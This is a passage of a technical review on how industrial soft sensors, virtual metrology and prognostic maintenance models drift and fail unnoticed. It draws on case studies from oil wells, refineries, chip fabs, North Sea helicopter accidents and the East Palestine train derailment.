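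A later review, *Virtual Sensing Technology in Process Industries* (Kano and Fujiwara, 2013), again lists changes in process characteristics and operating conditions first among the practical issues raised in a questionnaire. Its list also includes the reliability of soft sensors and an issue missing from the 2009 list, differences between individual pieces of equipment of the same type. That problem is familiar in chip making, where two machines of the same model can need different estimators.

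### Measured rates of decay

Oil wells provide some of the best long records, because many have a physical flow meter or regular flow tests to check the estimates against. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Virtual Flow Metering* (2021) reports an experiment on 60 wells that separates the effect of time from the general difficulty of the task. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network for each well and tested them on two three-month periods. One period came from the middle of the record, with training data on both sides. The other was the last three months, with all the training data earlier, as in real use.

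| Test period | Median error across wells | Error exceeded by one well in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Three months in the middle of the record | 4.8–5.9% | 11.5–16.0% |
| Last three months | 8.9–12.4% | 24.3–40.0% |

The ranges cover the four kinds of network, and each error is the average miss as a percentage of the measured flow. The median error roughly doubled, although no model was more than three months old. The final months may have been harder to predict for some wells, but such a consistent difference across four kinds of network suggests that error also grows with time. A team that tests a new soft sensor on randomly chosen laboratory results from the middle of its data will overestimate the sensor's accuracy, because that test is easier than predicting later results.

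Hotvedt and colleagues followed ten wells on the Edvard Grieg field off Norway for more than five years, collecting 26,743 observations. To find how soon the inputs moved away from the training data, they first applied Hotelling's T² test to nine of the wells over the second half of 2018. The test measures how far new readings lie from the old average, allowing for normal scatter. It detected a shift after about two weeks in two wells, and after about five months in the two slowest to shift.

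They then trained six types of model, from a straight line to a set of physical equations, and refitted them at different intervals from January 2019 onward. The average error across all wells and models was 13.7 percent with a refit every six months, 10.8 percent with a refit every two weeks, and 3.7 percent with an update after every new measurement. On the six-month schedule, the error rose until each refit and then dropped. The physical equations had the highest average error on that schedule, 18.1 percent against 12.4 percent for an ordinary neural network, so being based on physics did not keep a model from going out of date.

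Part of the gap between 13.7 and 3.7 percent comes from the continuously updated models having a very recent measurement, rather than from decay in the other models. Those models predicted the next measurement, on average less than a day away, and simply repeating the last measured flow beat nearly all the models that waited for a scheduled refit. Some of the apparent error may also come from drift in the physical meters used as the reference. But the figures understate the decay in the many plants that leave their models alone for more than six months, the longest any model in the study went without a refit.

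How soon the inputs shifted was also a poor guide to the size of the error. Well 2 was one of the two slowest to shift, yet with six-monthly refits its error averaged 21 percent over the six model types. Well 9 shifted after about two weeks, and its error averaged 9 percent. The shift test used data from 2018 and the errors come from later years, which may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, a plant can't set one refit interval for all its estimators by watching how fast the readings move.

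Some estimators last much longer. *Soft Sensor for Bottom-Hole Pressure Estimation in Petroleum Wells* (2026) tested a neural network that estimates the pressure at the bottom of offshore wells. In one well with a long history, the estimate remained highly accurate throughout, even though the reservoir was heavily depleted and the shares of gas and water had risen. This result comes from one well, and the researchers still recommend periodic updates wherever they expect drift. They also warn that wells far outside the range of the training data may need their own retuning.

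The water-treatment example is a detector rather than a soft sensor, but it goes out of date in the same way. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a small working purification plant built for security experiments. Their model predicts the readings of 51 sensors and actuators every ten seconds and raises an alarm when its prediction error jumps. They trained it on a few days of normal operation in 2015 and set the alarm threshold to give about one false alarm per thousand readings, or roughly one every three hours.

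The detector raised more false alarms on recordings from 2017 and 2019. The 2017 recording covered six days of normal operation with no attacks, and its false alarm rate was about one in a hundred, or three to four alarms an hour. Most came from the same few sensors, so Koistinen and colleagues are confident that those signals had drifted, though they did not examine the cause. Two recordings two years apart can't show whether the drift was gradual or happened in one step.

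After the 2015 model's alarm threshold was reset using the 2017 data, its false-alarm rate stayed at the target on the 2019 recordings, but it no longer caught the attacks effectively. A model retrained from scratch on the 2017 data had the same problem. The 2019 recordings last only four hours each and contain five or six attacks, so the result is weak evidence about any particular remedy. Still, an operator who watched only the false-alarm rate would have concluded that the recalibration had worked.

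### Do causal inputs last longer?

If some inputs follow the product only by coincidence or habit, leaving them out should make a sensor more durable. Cao, Wang and colleagues make this case in their 2025 review, *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*. They define stability as consistent performance while operating conditions and data vary, and recommend choosing inputs that influence the product over inputs that merely correlate with it. In the invented example, this rule would exclude the second column's steam flow, so the sensor would keep working under the new controller.

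*Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling* (Chen, Li and Zio, 2026) automates the choice of inputs with a method called cross mapping. Its premise is that if a reading influences the product, the product's history carries traces of that reading. To test the tray 5 temperature, the program takes the last few C5 values and searches the record for earlier moments when C5 had followed nearly the same path. It averages the tray temperatures at those moments, giving closer matches more weight. It then scores how well these averages track the real temperatures, and counts the temperature as an influence if the score is high enough. It repeats the test for different time delays, since a change in one part of a plant takes time to reach another, and keeps the inputs whose scores exceed the threshold that gives the best predictions on validation data.

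One version of the method counts all influence, including influence that passes through other variables, and the other tries to count only direct influence. In two industrial cases, the first version reduced the average error by about 8.9 percent compared with the best existing selection method. The second did better in the worst scenario, where it reduced the error by a further 7.7 percent. Both gains are modest compared with the doubling of error in the 60 oil wells, and neither measures how many more months a sensor will last before it needs refitting.

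Causal selection helps mainly when people change how they run the plant, because those changes break coincidental correlations. It doesn't help when a thermometer drifts, because the temperature is still a legitimate input even though the reading is wrong. It also doesn't help when no instrument measures an important cause. In the column, the propane share of the feed changes the true C5 even at constant tray temperatures, and no choice among the existing readings will reveal that change.

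Accepting only causes as inputs could exclude good ones. On a distillation tray, composition and pressure determine the liquid's boiling temperature, so the tray temperature is an effect of composition, yet it is the most useful reading the plant has. An input is useful if its relationship to the product will hold when conditions change, and a physical law can guarantee that whether the input is a cause or an effect.

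Data from similar equipment may help more. One of the six model types that Hotvedt and colleagues tested was a neural network trained on all ten wells together, with a few parameters specific to each. With refits every six months, its average error was 8.3 percent, the lowest of the six. When the researchers trained the models only on the occasional well tests, its error was 12.1 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for networks trained on one well at a time and 21.8 percent for the physical equations. A likely reason is that the wells were at different stages of life, so conditions that were new to one well had already occurred in another. A refinery with a single debutanizer has no similar units whose data it could combine in this way.

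## What happened when estimators went wrong in working plants, and who noticed?

In the published cases, engineers usually found a bad estimate by comparing it with laboratory results or noticing that the control that relied on it kept performing worse than expected. The accounts seldom record when an error began, so its duration is unknown, and they rarely estimate its financial cost. The fullest history comes from a pipeline in the Canadian oil sands, where engineers tried three ways of determining the same quantity.

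### A froth pipeline in Alberta

Oil-sands plants use hot water to wash bitumen, a heavy, tar-like oil, out of sand, producing a froth of bitumen, water and clay. The company Syncrude adds more hot water to the froth and pumps it from one site to another. Too little water can plug the line, while too much means that the plant at the far end has to reprocess the froth, and some bitumen is lost. *Froth Pipeline Water Content Estimation and Control*, a 2015 conference paper by Miao, Xu and colleagues from the University of Alberta and Syncrude, describes what happened when the company tried to control the water automatically.

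Syncrude had an online water-content analyzer on each of its two parallel pumping lines, or trains. Both analyzers were unreliable, and their readings sometimes dropped below zero, which operators could tell was wrong. The laboratory's results were trustworthy, but they came about every hour and a half and were already an hour old.

The engineers then fitted a soft sensor to past data. It needed heavy maintenance and did not deliver the control performance they expected. It did worst when one set of booster pumps was out of service and the froth ran through a crossover pipe to the other set. After the switch, a flow meter that normally measures one train's froth may be measuring the other's, or both, so the same readings correspond to a different water content. This abrupt relationship drift recurs with every pump change.

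Its replacement was a mass balance program that tracks the water entering and leaving three froth tanks, adds the hot water, and works out from the pumps and flow meters which of five routes the froth is taking. In August 2013 the team ran it on live data and compared its estimates with laboratory results. The two agreed well on Train 2, but Train 1 had an obvious, lasting gap, which Miao and colleagues suspect came from large errors in the plant's instruments.

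The gap on Train 1 averaged about 1.6 percentage points. This follows from the mean squared error of 3.96, of which random scatter accounts for only 1.36. (The paper labels the 3.96 a root mean square error, but the figures only fit together if it is a mean square.) With a controller attached, that error would have put the real water content 1.6 points off target while the screen showed it on target. The engineers found the error before a controller was connected, so no product was affected. The instruments themselves may have been wrong for much longer.

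They corrected it with a gradual bias update, in which each new laboratory result goes to a small controller with integral action that shifts the estimate. The average size of the error fell from 1.72 to 0.91 points on Train 1 and from 0.95 to 0.90 on Train 2, which had little bias to remove. The scatter on Train 1 stayed at about 1.2 points, because shifting an estimate up or down does not reduce scatter.

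The estimate started to control the hot water only after that. The loop runs every minute and makes no correction while the estimate is within a band around its target. The standard deviation of the water content fell from 2.25 points in 2012, when there was no such control, to 1.19 points, and the average moved from 28.8 to 28.0 percent. Miao and colleagues report that the sensors have run continuously since, with a very significant economic benefit that they do not quantify. The frequent laboratory results probably explain much of this success. An error that starts just after one sample shows up in the laboratory's figures within about two and a half hours, whereas on the invented debutanizer the same error could go unmeasured for more than a day.

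### A crude unit in Singapore

A refinery in Singapore had a harder problem with its feed, because its crude distillation unit processed a new blend every one to six days. The share of crude that became distillate products ranged from 52 to 70 percent by volume, and weights fitted to one blend could have been out of date within the week. *Crude Unit Advanced Controls Pass Accuracy and Repeatability Tests* (Yip, Landells and Mackay, 1994) describes estimates that nevertheless ran in closed loop. Three of them fed controllers: the kerosene's flash point (the temperature at which its vapor can ignite), its freezing point, and the temperature by which 90 percent of the diesel has boiled off.

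The estimates came from a model owned by BP. Every six minutes it used current temperatures, pressures and flows to reconstruct the boiling curve of the crude in the column, then calculated the product properties from that curve. A new blend therefore changed the model's starting point within minutes, without refitting. The freezing point was a partial exception, because it relied on stored data for one typical blend. Yip and colleagues thought this shortcut probably worked only because the refinery needed the freezing point of kerosene, not of anything heavier.

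The team also felt that people who had installed the model earlier had paid too little attention to the tuning data and had not set proper acceptance tests. In Singapore they rejected any data set taken while the unit was unsteady or in which the measured flows in and out did not balance. They took particular care that the imbalance did not depend on the crude. Tuning can correct for a meter that always reads 1 percent high, but a meter error that varies with the crude appears in the model as a change in the product.

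The model then had to pass four tests. Its output had to remain stable when the unit was steady and move in the right direction when the feed or the yields changed. It had to track the laboratory results for four weeks, during which the team investigated any change they could not explain, and its errors had to stay within limits that allowed for the repeatability of the laboratory measurements.

Once the loops were running, checks in the control system dealt with missing inputs, failed calculations and computer breakdowns without anyone calling out an engineer. Detecting a plausible wrong number, however, would still depend on the laboratory. Yip and colleagues put the extra profit from all the unit's new controls at about $8 million a year and say the figure was independently verified. By then the quality loops had been running for about a year and a half. Two of the three authors worked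 for BP, which owned the model and part of the refinery, and the article mentions no estimate that went wrong in service.

### A model built for every estimate

*Long-Term Industrial Applications of Inferential Control System* (Seki, Takinami and colleagues, 2014) reports that Showa Denko kept its estimates current with a just-in-time soft sensor. For each new estimate, the sensor fits a small partial least squares (PLS) model to stored past samples, giving more weight to those most similar to the current readings, so the model's coefficients are not fixed.

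At the company's Oita works, one such sensor estimates an impurity that the laboratory measures about once a day. Its store holds 297 selected older samples plus the 30 newest, so roughly the last month is always represented. Model predictive control uses the estimate to keep the impurity close to its upper limit. After the plant introduced both the soft sensor and model predictive control there, the impurity varied about a third less and one of the two towers used 25 percent less steam, although the comparison covers only one month before and one month after.

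On another Oita column, the just-in-time sensor replaced an ordinary PLS sensor that was already feeding the controller. The new sensor's error against laboratory measurements was 30 percent smaller, and the product stayed about a quarter closer to its limit. The old sensor ran in May and June 2011 and the new one in October and November, so part of the difference may be due to the season or the feed. If the change of sensor caused most of it, the old sensor had been wasting money without any visible failure, and the loss came to light only when a better one replaced it. *Integration of Product Quality Estimation and Operating Condition Monitoring for Efficient Operation*, by Kamohara, Takinami and colleagues, describes a separate system for testing the validity of the soft sensor on the same company's ethylene fractionator.

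### When engineers blame the laboratory

All these plants relied on laboratory results, and a good soft sensor gives managers a reason to pay for fewer of them. Chemical Processing's *Soft sensors win hard jobs* (2006) collects statements from companies that had put soft sensors in closed loops. At a SABIC polyethylene plant in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, the sensors cut laboratory samples by 75 percent. The Brazilian producer Politeno needed five fewer analysts. It also reported 40 percent less off-specification product when switching between grades, which it said amounted to 4,000 to 5,000 extra tonnes of saleable plastic a year.

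The SABIC engineer, Oktay Karagoz, often trusted the sensor over the laboratory. He attributed 5 percent of the laboratory's errors to the chromatograph and 95 percent to how people took, moved and analyzed the samples, for example when plastic from the previous grade was still in the sample port. He may well have been right about his plant. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022), whose lead author worked at a refinery in Burnaby, Canada, also lists sample lines that nobody flushed and laboratory instruments that drift until someone calibrates them. But the same list includes fouling, feed changes and plugged pressure taps, all of which make the soft sensor wrong while the laboratory is right.

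A single mismatch between the estimator and the laboratory looks the same whether the laboratory is wrong or a sensor has drifted. Engineers who expect laboratory errors will explain away the first few signs of drift, and with sampling cut by three-quarters, the next sign takes four times as long to arrive.

Operators decide every day whether to trust a sample result. In a common arrangement that Siang and colleagues describe, the operator flips a switch when taking a sample, so that the software can later compare the result with the estimate from that moment. The operator then accepts or rejects the result, and only accepted results adjust the estimate. This step can keep a contaminated sample from corrupting the estimate, but it also lets an operator reject a correct result because it disagrees with an estimate that has been steady for weeks. Siang and colleagues don't report how often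 either happens.

Soft sensors reportedly often fail to provide lasting value after commissioning. Many of these failures are probably undramatic. A manager at the software vendor Pavilion Technologies told Chemical Processing that operators who think a model is no better than their own guess will probably stop using it. The operators have then noticed the problem, but the only sign of it may be a controller switched to manual.

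Conditions that can make estimators go wrong seem to be common. *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (Chemical Processing, 2014), by three engineers at Dow and a retired colleague, estimates that at least 30 percent of soft sensors in use have to work about 20 percent outside the range of their training data, for reasons that include changes in product demand, readjusted controllers and altered equipment. The article gives no data for this figure, and it promotes a type of sensor that Dow developed. That promotional interest makes its admission of the sensor's limits more persuasive. The engineers recommend building a new model after a new control system, a redesigned unit or a new type of product.

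### Virtual metrology: the estimate for one wafer sets the recipe for the next

Unlike a distillation controller, which can still correct the liquid in the column, a wafer controller receives its estimate after the wafer is finished and can only adjust later wafers. *Machine Learning based CVD Virtual Metrology in Mass Produced Semiconductor Process* studies chemical vapor deposition, in which gases react to leave a thin insulating layer on the wafer. The controller there uses each estimated thickness to set the deposition time for the next wafer, as in the run-to-run loop described earlier, so a steady prediction error gradually passes into the recipe.

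In an invented example, a machine deposits 2 nanometers per second and runs for 50 seconds to reach a target of 100 nanometers. The machine is working perfectly, but the model has started to underestimate the thickness by 2 nanometers. The controller corrects for half of each discrepancy to avoid overreacting to noise.

| Wafer | Deposition time (s) | True thickness (nm) | Model's estimate (nm) |
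|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 98.00 |
| 2 | 50.50 | 101.00 | 99.00 |
| 3 | 50.75 | 101.50 | 99.50 |
| 4 | 50.88 | 101.75 | 99.75 |
| 10 | 51.00 | 102.00 | 100.00 |

By the tenth wafer, the full prediction error has carried over into the recipe. On a chart of the estimates, this looks like a brief dip, after which the machine recovered.

Occasional real measurements do not end the problem unless they correct the model as well as the recipe. Suppose the factory measures one wafer in 25 and the controller uses that value instead of the model's. The tool reports 102 nanometers, the controller removes half of the extra time, and the next wafer comes out at 101. The controller then returns to the model's low readings, and by the fifth wafer the thickness is back at 101.9.

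Random errors do less harm than consistent ones. If the model's errors average zero and are independent from wafer to wafer, with a standard deviation of 1 nanometer, this controller passes on only about 0.6 nanometers of scatter. The deposition paper judges virtual metrology by its prediction accuracy because accuracy directly affects control. But two models whose errors are the same size on average can affect the wafers very differently if one scatters around the truth and the other is always low.

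Published results from live factories are scarce. *Advanced process control by machine learning-based virtual metrology for high product mix* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2024) addresses factories that make many different chips on the same machines. A chip's layout affects how thick the film grows, but an ordinary model uses only data from the machine's sensors and has no information about the layout. Lee and colleagues add layout features, extracted with commercial software from Siemens, and update the model when its prediction error grows. They report much less variation in film thickness, but in control simulations, not in a working factory. The updates also depend on measured wafers, because the prediction error can't be calculated without a measurement.

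Factories have not adopted virtual metrology as widely as the research literature might suggest. Choi and colleagues name three obstacles: few measured wafers, process drift, and models that do not carry over from one machine or process condition to another. The first two make each other worse, because a model needs frequent measurements to stay accurate as the process drifts, but factories install virtual metrology to measure fewer wafers.

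### How long an error could last

None of the accounts here gives the time between when an error began and when it was discovered. The nearest substitute is the time between independent checks, because a wrong estimate that looks plausible usually goes unnoticed until the next check.

| Case | Consumer of the estimate | What went wrong | What revealed it | Time between checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
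| Syncrude, fitted sensor | Hot-water control (intended) | Poor estimates during crossovers | Disappointing performance in use | About 1.5 hours, plus 1 hour for analysis |
| Syncrude, mass balance, Train 1 | None yet | Bias of about 1.6 points | Laboratory results in a live trial | The same |
| Singapore crude unit | Quality controllers | No wrong estimate reported | Automatic checks for failed runs | 6 minutes for failed runs; not given for the laboratory |
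| Showa Denko, older PLS sensor | Model predictive control | Larger errors than its replacement | Laboratory results, once the replacement was running | Not given |
| SABIC polyethylene | Model predictive control | Sensor and laboratory disagreed | Laboratory results, which the engineer often distrusted | Four times longer than before the sensors |
| Film thickness (Lee and colleagues, simulated) | Run-to-run controller | Chamber drift and new layouts | Prediction error on measured wafers | Until the next measured wafer |

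In other closed-loop installations, the time between measurements ranges from minutes to half a day. Dow's propylene column gets an analysis every 10 minutes, and Sasol's alcohol columns in Germany get a chromatograph result every 15 to 20 minutes. The Worsley alumina refinery in Australia, which estimates the moisture in its product, gets two laboratory results a day.

Some checks also catch less than their frequency suggests. *Application of PLS-Based Regression for Monitoring Bitumen Recovery in a Separation Cell*, by Raghavan, Shah and colleagues, describes a sensor at Suncor, another oil-sands company. One of its three reference measurements comes from a container that fills gradually over 12 hours. If the estimate were 3 points too high for four of those hours and accurate for the rest, its 12-hour average would differ from the mixed sample by only 1 point. Suncor used this sensor to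 warn staff of falling recovery, and no controller acted on it.

Reported costs are even harder to find than reported delays. *Crude-unit control system pays off at Louisiana refinery*, in Oil & Gas Journal, gives one reason to expect that errors are expensive. At Marathon Ashland's crude unit, the estimated product qualities are always active constraints, meaning the controller is always operating at one or more quality limits, so an error starts to cost money as soon as it appears. Like most of the other articles, this one focuses on the system's financial benefits.

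### What gets published

Lawrence and colleagues sorted 534 soft-sensor publications from 2015 to 2023 by the evidence they offered. Of these, 414 relied on recorded industrial data, 107 relied on simulated data, and only 13, about 2 percent, reported use in a plant. None of the 87 publications on deep neural networks were among the 13. Lawrence and colleagues caution that companies may not report all their applications, so the true number of working sensors is certainly higher, but the unreported applications also include those that failed.

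"Industrial data" usually means a replay, in which researchers feed a plant's old readings to a new model and compare its output with the old laboratory results, though titles do not always make this clear. In *Semi-supervised online soft sensor maintenance experiences in the chemical industry*, Lu and Chiang (2018) used industrial data to simulate online behavior and test a strategy for updating soft sensors. The strategy improved predictions and alerted engineers when a poor initial model needed rebuilding. This is useful evidence about the strategy, but the test did not affect how a plant was controlled.

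Replaying recorded plant data can show how wrong an estimate would have been, but not how a controller would have responded to the error, because the valves in the recording were responding to something else. When no controller acts on a drifting estimate, the estimate moves visibly away from the laboratory results, so replays make silent errors look easier to catch than they are.

The people who wrote up the live cases had reasons to report success. Syncrude's engineers wrote about their own sensor, BP's engineers wrote about their own model, and the 2006 article quotes vendors and their customers. Syncrude's engineers reported the failure of their fitted sensor because they had built a better one and needed to explain why. The weak acceptance testing in BP's earlier installations is mentioned in a single sentence, for much the same reason. A plant that switched its sensor off had no remedy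 to present, so its engineers had little reason to write a paper.

The shortage of published disasters is poor evidence that disasters are rare. In the 2009 Japanese survey, whose respondents were engineers with no product to sell, loss of accuracy was the most common complaint. Vendors also said in 2006 that far more estimates were going straight to controllers. Pavilion put the closed-loop share among its customers at 80 percent, up from 20 percent ten years earlier. Fuller accounts of measurement errors exist where operators must report them, as with feedwater meters in nuclear power stations.

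## Why is a failing prognostic model harder to catch?

In the invented debutanizer example, the laboratory checks the soft sensor 365 times a year. Maintenance staff can check a prognostic model only when a machine breaks down or someone opens it. Because they use the model to prevent breakdowns, they collect less evidence about it the better it works. If the model gets worse, they may see only a few extra breakdowns, which are easy to attribute to bad luck.

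### From vibration to a work order

Many prognostic systems use vibration recordings. A chipped gear tooth knocks once per turn of its shaft. Software cuts the recording into stretches one turn long and averages them, which cancels most of the noise out of step with the shaft and leaves the knock. It then computes a few numbers from the average, called condition indicators, such as the vibration energy at the frequency at which the gear's teeth meet. When an indicator crosses a threshold, the system raises an alert.

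*Air Accident Report 2/2011*, from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2011), describes such a system on the AS332 L2 Super Puma, a helicopter that carries workers to North Sea oil platforms. Eighteen vibration sensors covered the engines, gearboxes and rotors, and the system collected most of its data in steady cruise. Engineers usually downloaded the data to a ground computer once a day. An amber alert meant they should watch the component, and a red alert meant they should investigate it at once. The alert thresholds came from statistics on the fleet and on individual helicopters.

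A remaining-life model also estimates when an indicator will reach its failure level. Suppose the vibration of a pump bearing is 4.0 millimeters per second and rising by 0.25 a week, and the plant sets the failure level at 7.0. A straight line gives (7.0 − 4.0) / 0.25 = 12 weeks. A learned model replaces the straight line with a pattern fitted to earlier bearings. If the plant has a shutdown planned in ten weeks, the scheduling software books the replacement for then. If the next shutdown is 15 weeks away, the software requests an earlier stop. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that also automates this decision with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a maintenance policy by trial and error.

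### Replacement removes the evidence

If the plant replaces the pump bearing after ten weeks, as booked, nobody will know whether it would have lasted 11 weeks, 12 or 40. The mechanic may find wear on the old bearing, which shows that the alarm had a cause but not when the bearing would have failed. Statisticians call such a record censored, because it shows only that the bearing lasted at least ten weeks.

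If a model drifts toward predicting short lives, the plant replaces sound parts before they can fail, so the model's record looks perfect. The error still costs the plant money in spare parts and labor, much as giveaway costs the refinery. If the model drifts toward predicting long lives, a breakdown eventually reveals the error.

Retraining also becomes harder once a model is in service. Mechanics remove the parts with the worst readings early, so newer records contain hardly any parts that ran to failure, apart from those the model missed. Fink and colleagues list this shortage among the main obstacles in the field. Few records show a machine's true condition, and examples of faulty conditions may be partly or entirely missing.

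### Ten faults a year

Suppose a fleet of machines develops an average of ten serious faults a year. The model catches 90 percent of them, so an average of one a year ends in a breakdown. If something changes, perhaps the bearing supplier, and the model then catches only 60 percent, breakdowns rise to an average of four a year.

Rare, independent events like these follow the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of *k* events in a year with an average of *m* is

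e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

At the old average of one, four or more breakdowns would occur by chance in 1.9 percent of years, so a manager who sees four has good reason to suspect the model. But at the new average, 43 percent of years would have three or fewer, which may not stand out.

Waiting longer makes the decline easier to detect. Over two years, the chance of six or more breakdowns is 1.7 percent at the old rate and 81 percent at the new one. By then, however, the fleet has had about six breakdowns that the model would once have prevented. A smaller decline is much harder to detect. If the share of failures caught falls from 90 to 80 percent, breakdowns double, but the count stays below four in six years out of seven.

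Counting alarms is not much better. Correct alarms fall from nine a year to six, but even if the average stayed at nine, six or fewer would occur by chance in 21 percent of years. A manager may also think fewer alarms mean a healthier fleet.

Helicopter gearboxes provide even less data. The main gearbox of a Super Puma contains planet gears, which circle a central gear and have bearings built into them. These bearings can spall, meaning that metal flakes off their surface. The Accident Investigation Board Norway counted 29 cases of spalling from 2001 to 2016 in the second-stage planet gears of two Super Puma models, the AS332 L2 and the newer EC225, or fewer than two a year in total.

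### What investigators found in the records

Accident investigators recover the failed part and the monitoring data, so their reports can show whether the data contained a warning. The systems in these accidents used fixed rules or thresholds, some of which the software calculated from past readings. None was a learned model of remaining life.

| Accident | Basis of the alert | Warning in the data |
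|---|---|---|
| AS332 L2, North Sea, 2009 | Fixed rule for metal particles; statistical thresholds for vibration | Yes, from particles, 36 flying hours before |
| Two EC225s, North Sea, 2012 | Vibration thresholds learned from each helicopter's own readings | Yes, under 5 flying hours before |
| EC225, Norway, 2016 | Particle detection and vibration monitoring | No |
| S-92, North Sea, 2016 | Thresholds on vibration indicators | Yes, from the day before |
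| Freight train, Ohio, 2023 | Fixed temperature threshold | Yes, in the rise between two detectors |

### A metal chip in 2009

On 1 April 2009 an AS332 L2 helicopter lost its main rotor over the North Sea after a second-stage planet gear broke from fatigue, and all 16 people on board died. Besides the vibration system, the gearbox had a chip detector, a magnetic plug in the oil system with two contacts about 2.3 millimeters apart. It recorded a warning when metal bridged the contacts for 15 seconds. This simple rule worked, and the detector registered 667 warnings in one day, eight days before the crash.

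Nobody saw the alerts that day. The helicopter's data card held about ten hours of data, but the rotors had been running for longer, and the card apparently did not close down properly. With the card in that state, the ground computer loaded the data but displayed no alerts and printed no health report. The operator had seen the problem before but did not learn that it hid alerts until the investigation.

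The warnings came through the next day, 94 of them in one series of flights, and an engineer found a 2.88 by 0.8 millimeter sliver of metal on the detector. He did not think it unusual, because mechanics had replaced the rotor head on 1 March and that job had left particles in other helicopters' gearboxes.

The vibration system also showed an abnormal trend that day, on a different gear in the lower part of the gearbox. The engineers telephoned the manufacturer about the trend and mentioned the metal particles. By the manufacturer's account, its specialist believed the particles had come from the lower part. Nobody followed the procedure for the upper part, which was to open it and collect any particles on its magnets. The manufacturer's e-mail gave a limit of 50 square millimeters of particles and advised that the helicopter could fly the next morning if further checks found nothing abnormal.

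The engineers decided that the sliver was plating, which the manual classed as unimportant, and canceled a planned gearbox change. They then inspected the detectors at every turnaround in Aberdeen and found nothing more before the gear broke. The vibration trend that had prompted the call turned out to come from an error in the ground software.

That software had other faults that nobody had noticed:

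- None of the bearing indicators had a threshold, so the system could not raise a vibration alert about any bearing.
- The software used wrong speed ratios for the bearings in the upper part of the gearbox, which invalidated the indicators that looked for fault patterns.
- A 2007 modification moved one vibration sensor to another part of the gearbox. The accompanying software change covered the gears but not the bearings, so the system continued to treat the sensor's readings as data about bearings that it no longer monitored.

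The moved sensor is a case of relationship drift caused by maintenance, like the recalibrated thermometer on the invented column. Investigators discovered the move only because they followed up a rising trend that had begun in October 2008, when mechanics changed the part on which the sensor now sat. Comparing a soft sensor's estimates with laboratory measurements would probably have exposed such a mistake within days.

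Correct software might not have saved the helicopter. The manufacturer later reanalyzed the raw vibration data with extra indicators, and two of them rose in the final weeks, but its specialists said they would not have proposed any maintenance on that evidence.

### The same gear in 2016

After the 2009 accident, the manufacturer removed a ring of magnets that had been catching particles before they could reach the chip detector, and inspections became stricter. The manufacturer and the European regulator considered these changes enough to detect spalling early. In April 2016 an EC225 lost its main rotor near Bergen, killing all 13 people on board. A second-stage planet gear had again broken from fatigue.

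This time there was no warning. Accident Investigation Board Norway found that the chip detectors had collected nothing in the 260 flying hours since the gearbox was installed, and that the vibration data had no unusual trend. It concluded that the vibration system could not detect this kind of fracture, and that the chip detection system caught only 12 percent of the particles from that part of the gearbox.

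If each particle has an independent 12 percent chance of being caught, a gear must shed six particles before the chance of catching at least one exceeds 50 percent (1 − 0.88⁶ = 54 percent). This gear's cracks ran beneath the surface, and the damage released only 28 square millimeters of metal before the final break. Even a perfect detector would have collected less than the 50 square millimeters given in the 2009 e-mail, although the inspection rules had since changed.

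### Hours of warning, read once a day

In May and October 2012, two EC225 helicopters ditched in the North Sea after a gearbox shaft cracked in each and stopped the oil pumps. Rescuers picked up everyone, and the AAIB reported no serious injuries. The helicopters' alert software was the closest thing to a learned model in any of the accidents, because it calculated each threshold from the average of that helicopter's own past readings.

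AAIB (2012) found that one vibration indicator passed its learned amber threshold 4.62 flying hours before the loss of oil pressure in May and 4.75 hours before the loss in October. The learned thresholds for these two helicopters, 0.19 and 0.10, were far more sensitive than the fleet-wide maximum of 0.6 in force in May. But the system compared readings with thresholds only on the ground, after a flight, and both helicopters were operating within the published monitoring procedures.

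Thresholds of this kind can also miss a fault that develops slowly, because the high readings raise the average and the threshold rises with it. These cracks grew quickly, so they did not show this weakness.

On 28 December 2016, the crew of a Sikorsky S-92 helicopter lost control of the tail rotor while landing on a North Sea platform. The helicopter turned through about 180 degrees and stopped near the edge of the deck. Nobody was hurt. A bearing in the tail rotor's controls had failed 4.5 hours after the first abnormal reading (AAIB, 2017).

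The system had recorded that first series of abnormal readings the day before. The engineer who downloaded the data overnight saw a graph that "did not appear normal", according to Flight Safety Foundation, and asked a colleague about it, but the helicopter returned to service. AAIB's *Aircraft Accident Report 1/2018* (2018) attributes the missed warning to human limitations, the design of the ground software's display and an undocumented anomaly in how it showed data. The system recorded more abnormal readings on the first flight the next morning, but the crew and engineers could not see them until the helicopter returned to base.

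An alert can also precede a failure without preventing it. The AAIB's *Eurocopter AS332-L2, Super Puma, G-JSAR* describes a helicopter whose monitoring system had detected a potential problem in the main gearbox before a drive shaft there fractured in flight on 22 February 2003. The crew landed immediately on an oil platform because a chip warning light had come on in the cockpit.

### Hot bearings on the railroad

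Railroads check wheel bearings with hot-box detectors, trackside devices that measure each bearing's temperature as a train passes and usually trigger an alarm at a fixed threshold. In February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a bearing overheated. WHYY's *Here's the most thorough explanation yet for the train derailment* reports that the bearing was 38°F above the surrounding air at the first of three detectors, 103°F above at the second, 11 miles on, and 253°F above at the third, another 19 miles on. The railroad's threshold for stopping a train was 170°F.

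The bearing's temperature rose 65°F in the 11 miles between the first two detectors, or 5.9°F a mile. That rise was a warning, but the threshold could not detect it. At that rate, the bearing would have reached 170°F about 11 miles past the middle detector, roughly eight miles before the last one. This calculation is made in hindsight, and a railroad that stopped every train with a warming bearing would probably stop many sound trains.

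The industry kept the fixed rule after the derailment. The six biggest railroads promised to space detectors an average of 15 miles apart and to stop any train with a bearing more than 170°F above the surrounding air. According to Fortune (2024), these measures probably wouldn't have changed the outcome, because Norfolk Southern already used that threshold and its detectors there already averaged that spacing.

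Canadian investigators had found the same limitation. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R11T0034* describes a passenger train on which one bearing read 3.4 on the detector's scale, still below the alarm threshold, while the train's average was 1.7 to 1.8. After a bearing failed between detector stations and caused a 2013 derailment near Sudbury, the Board concluded that systems without real-time monitoring and trending may not detect bearings that are beginning to fail.

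### False alarms

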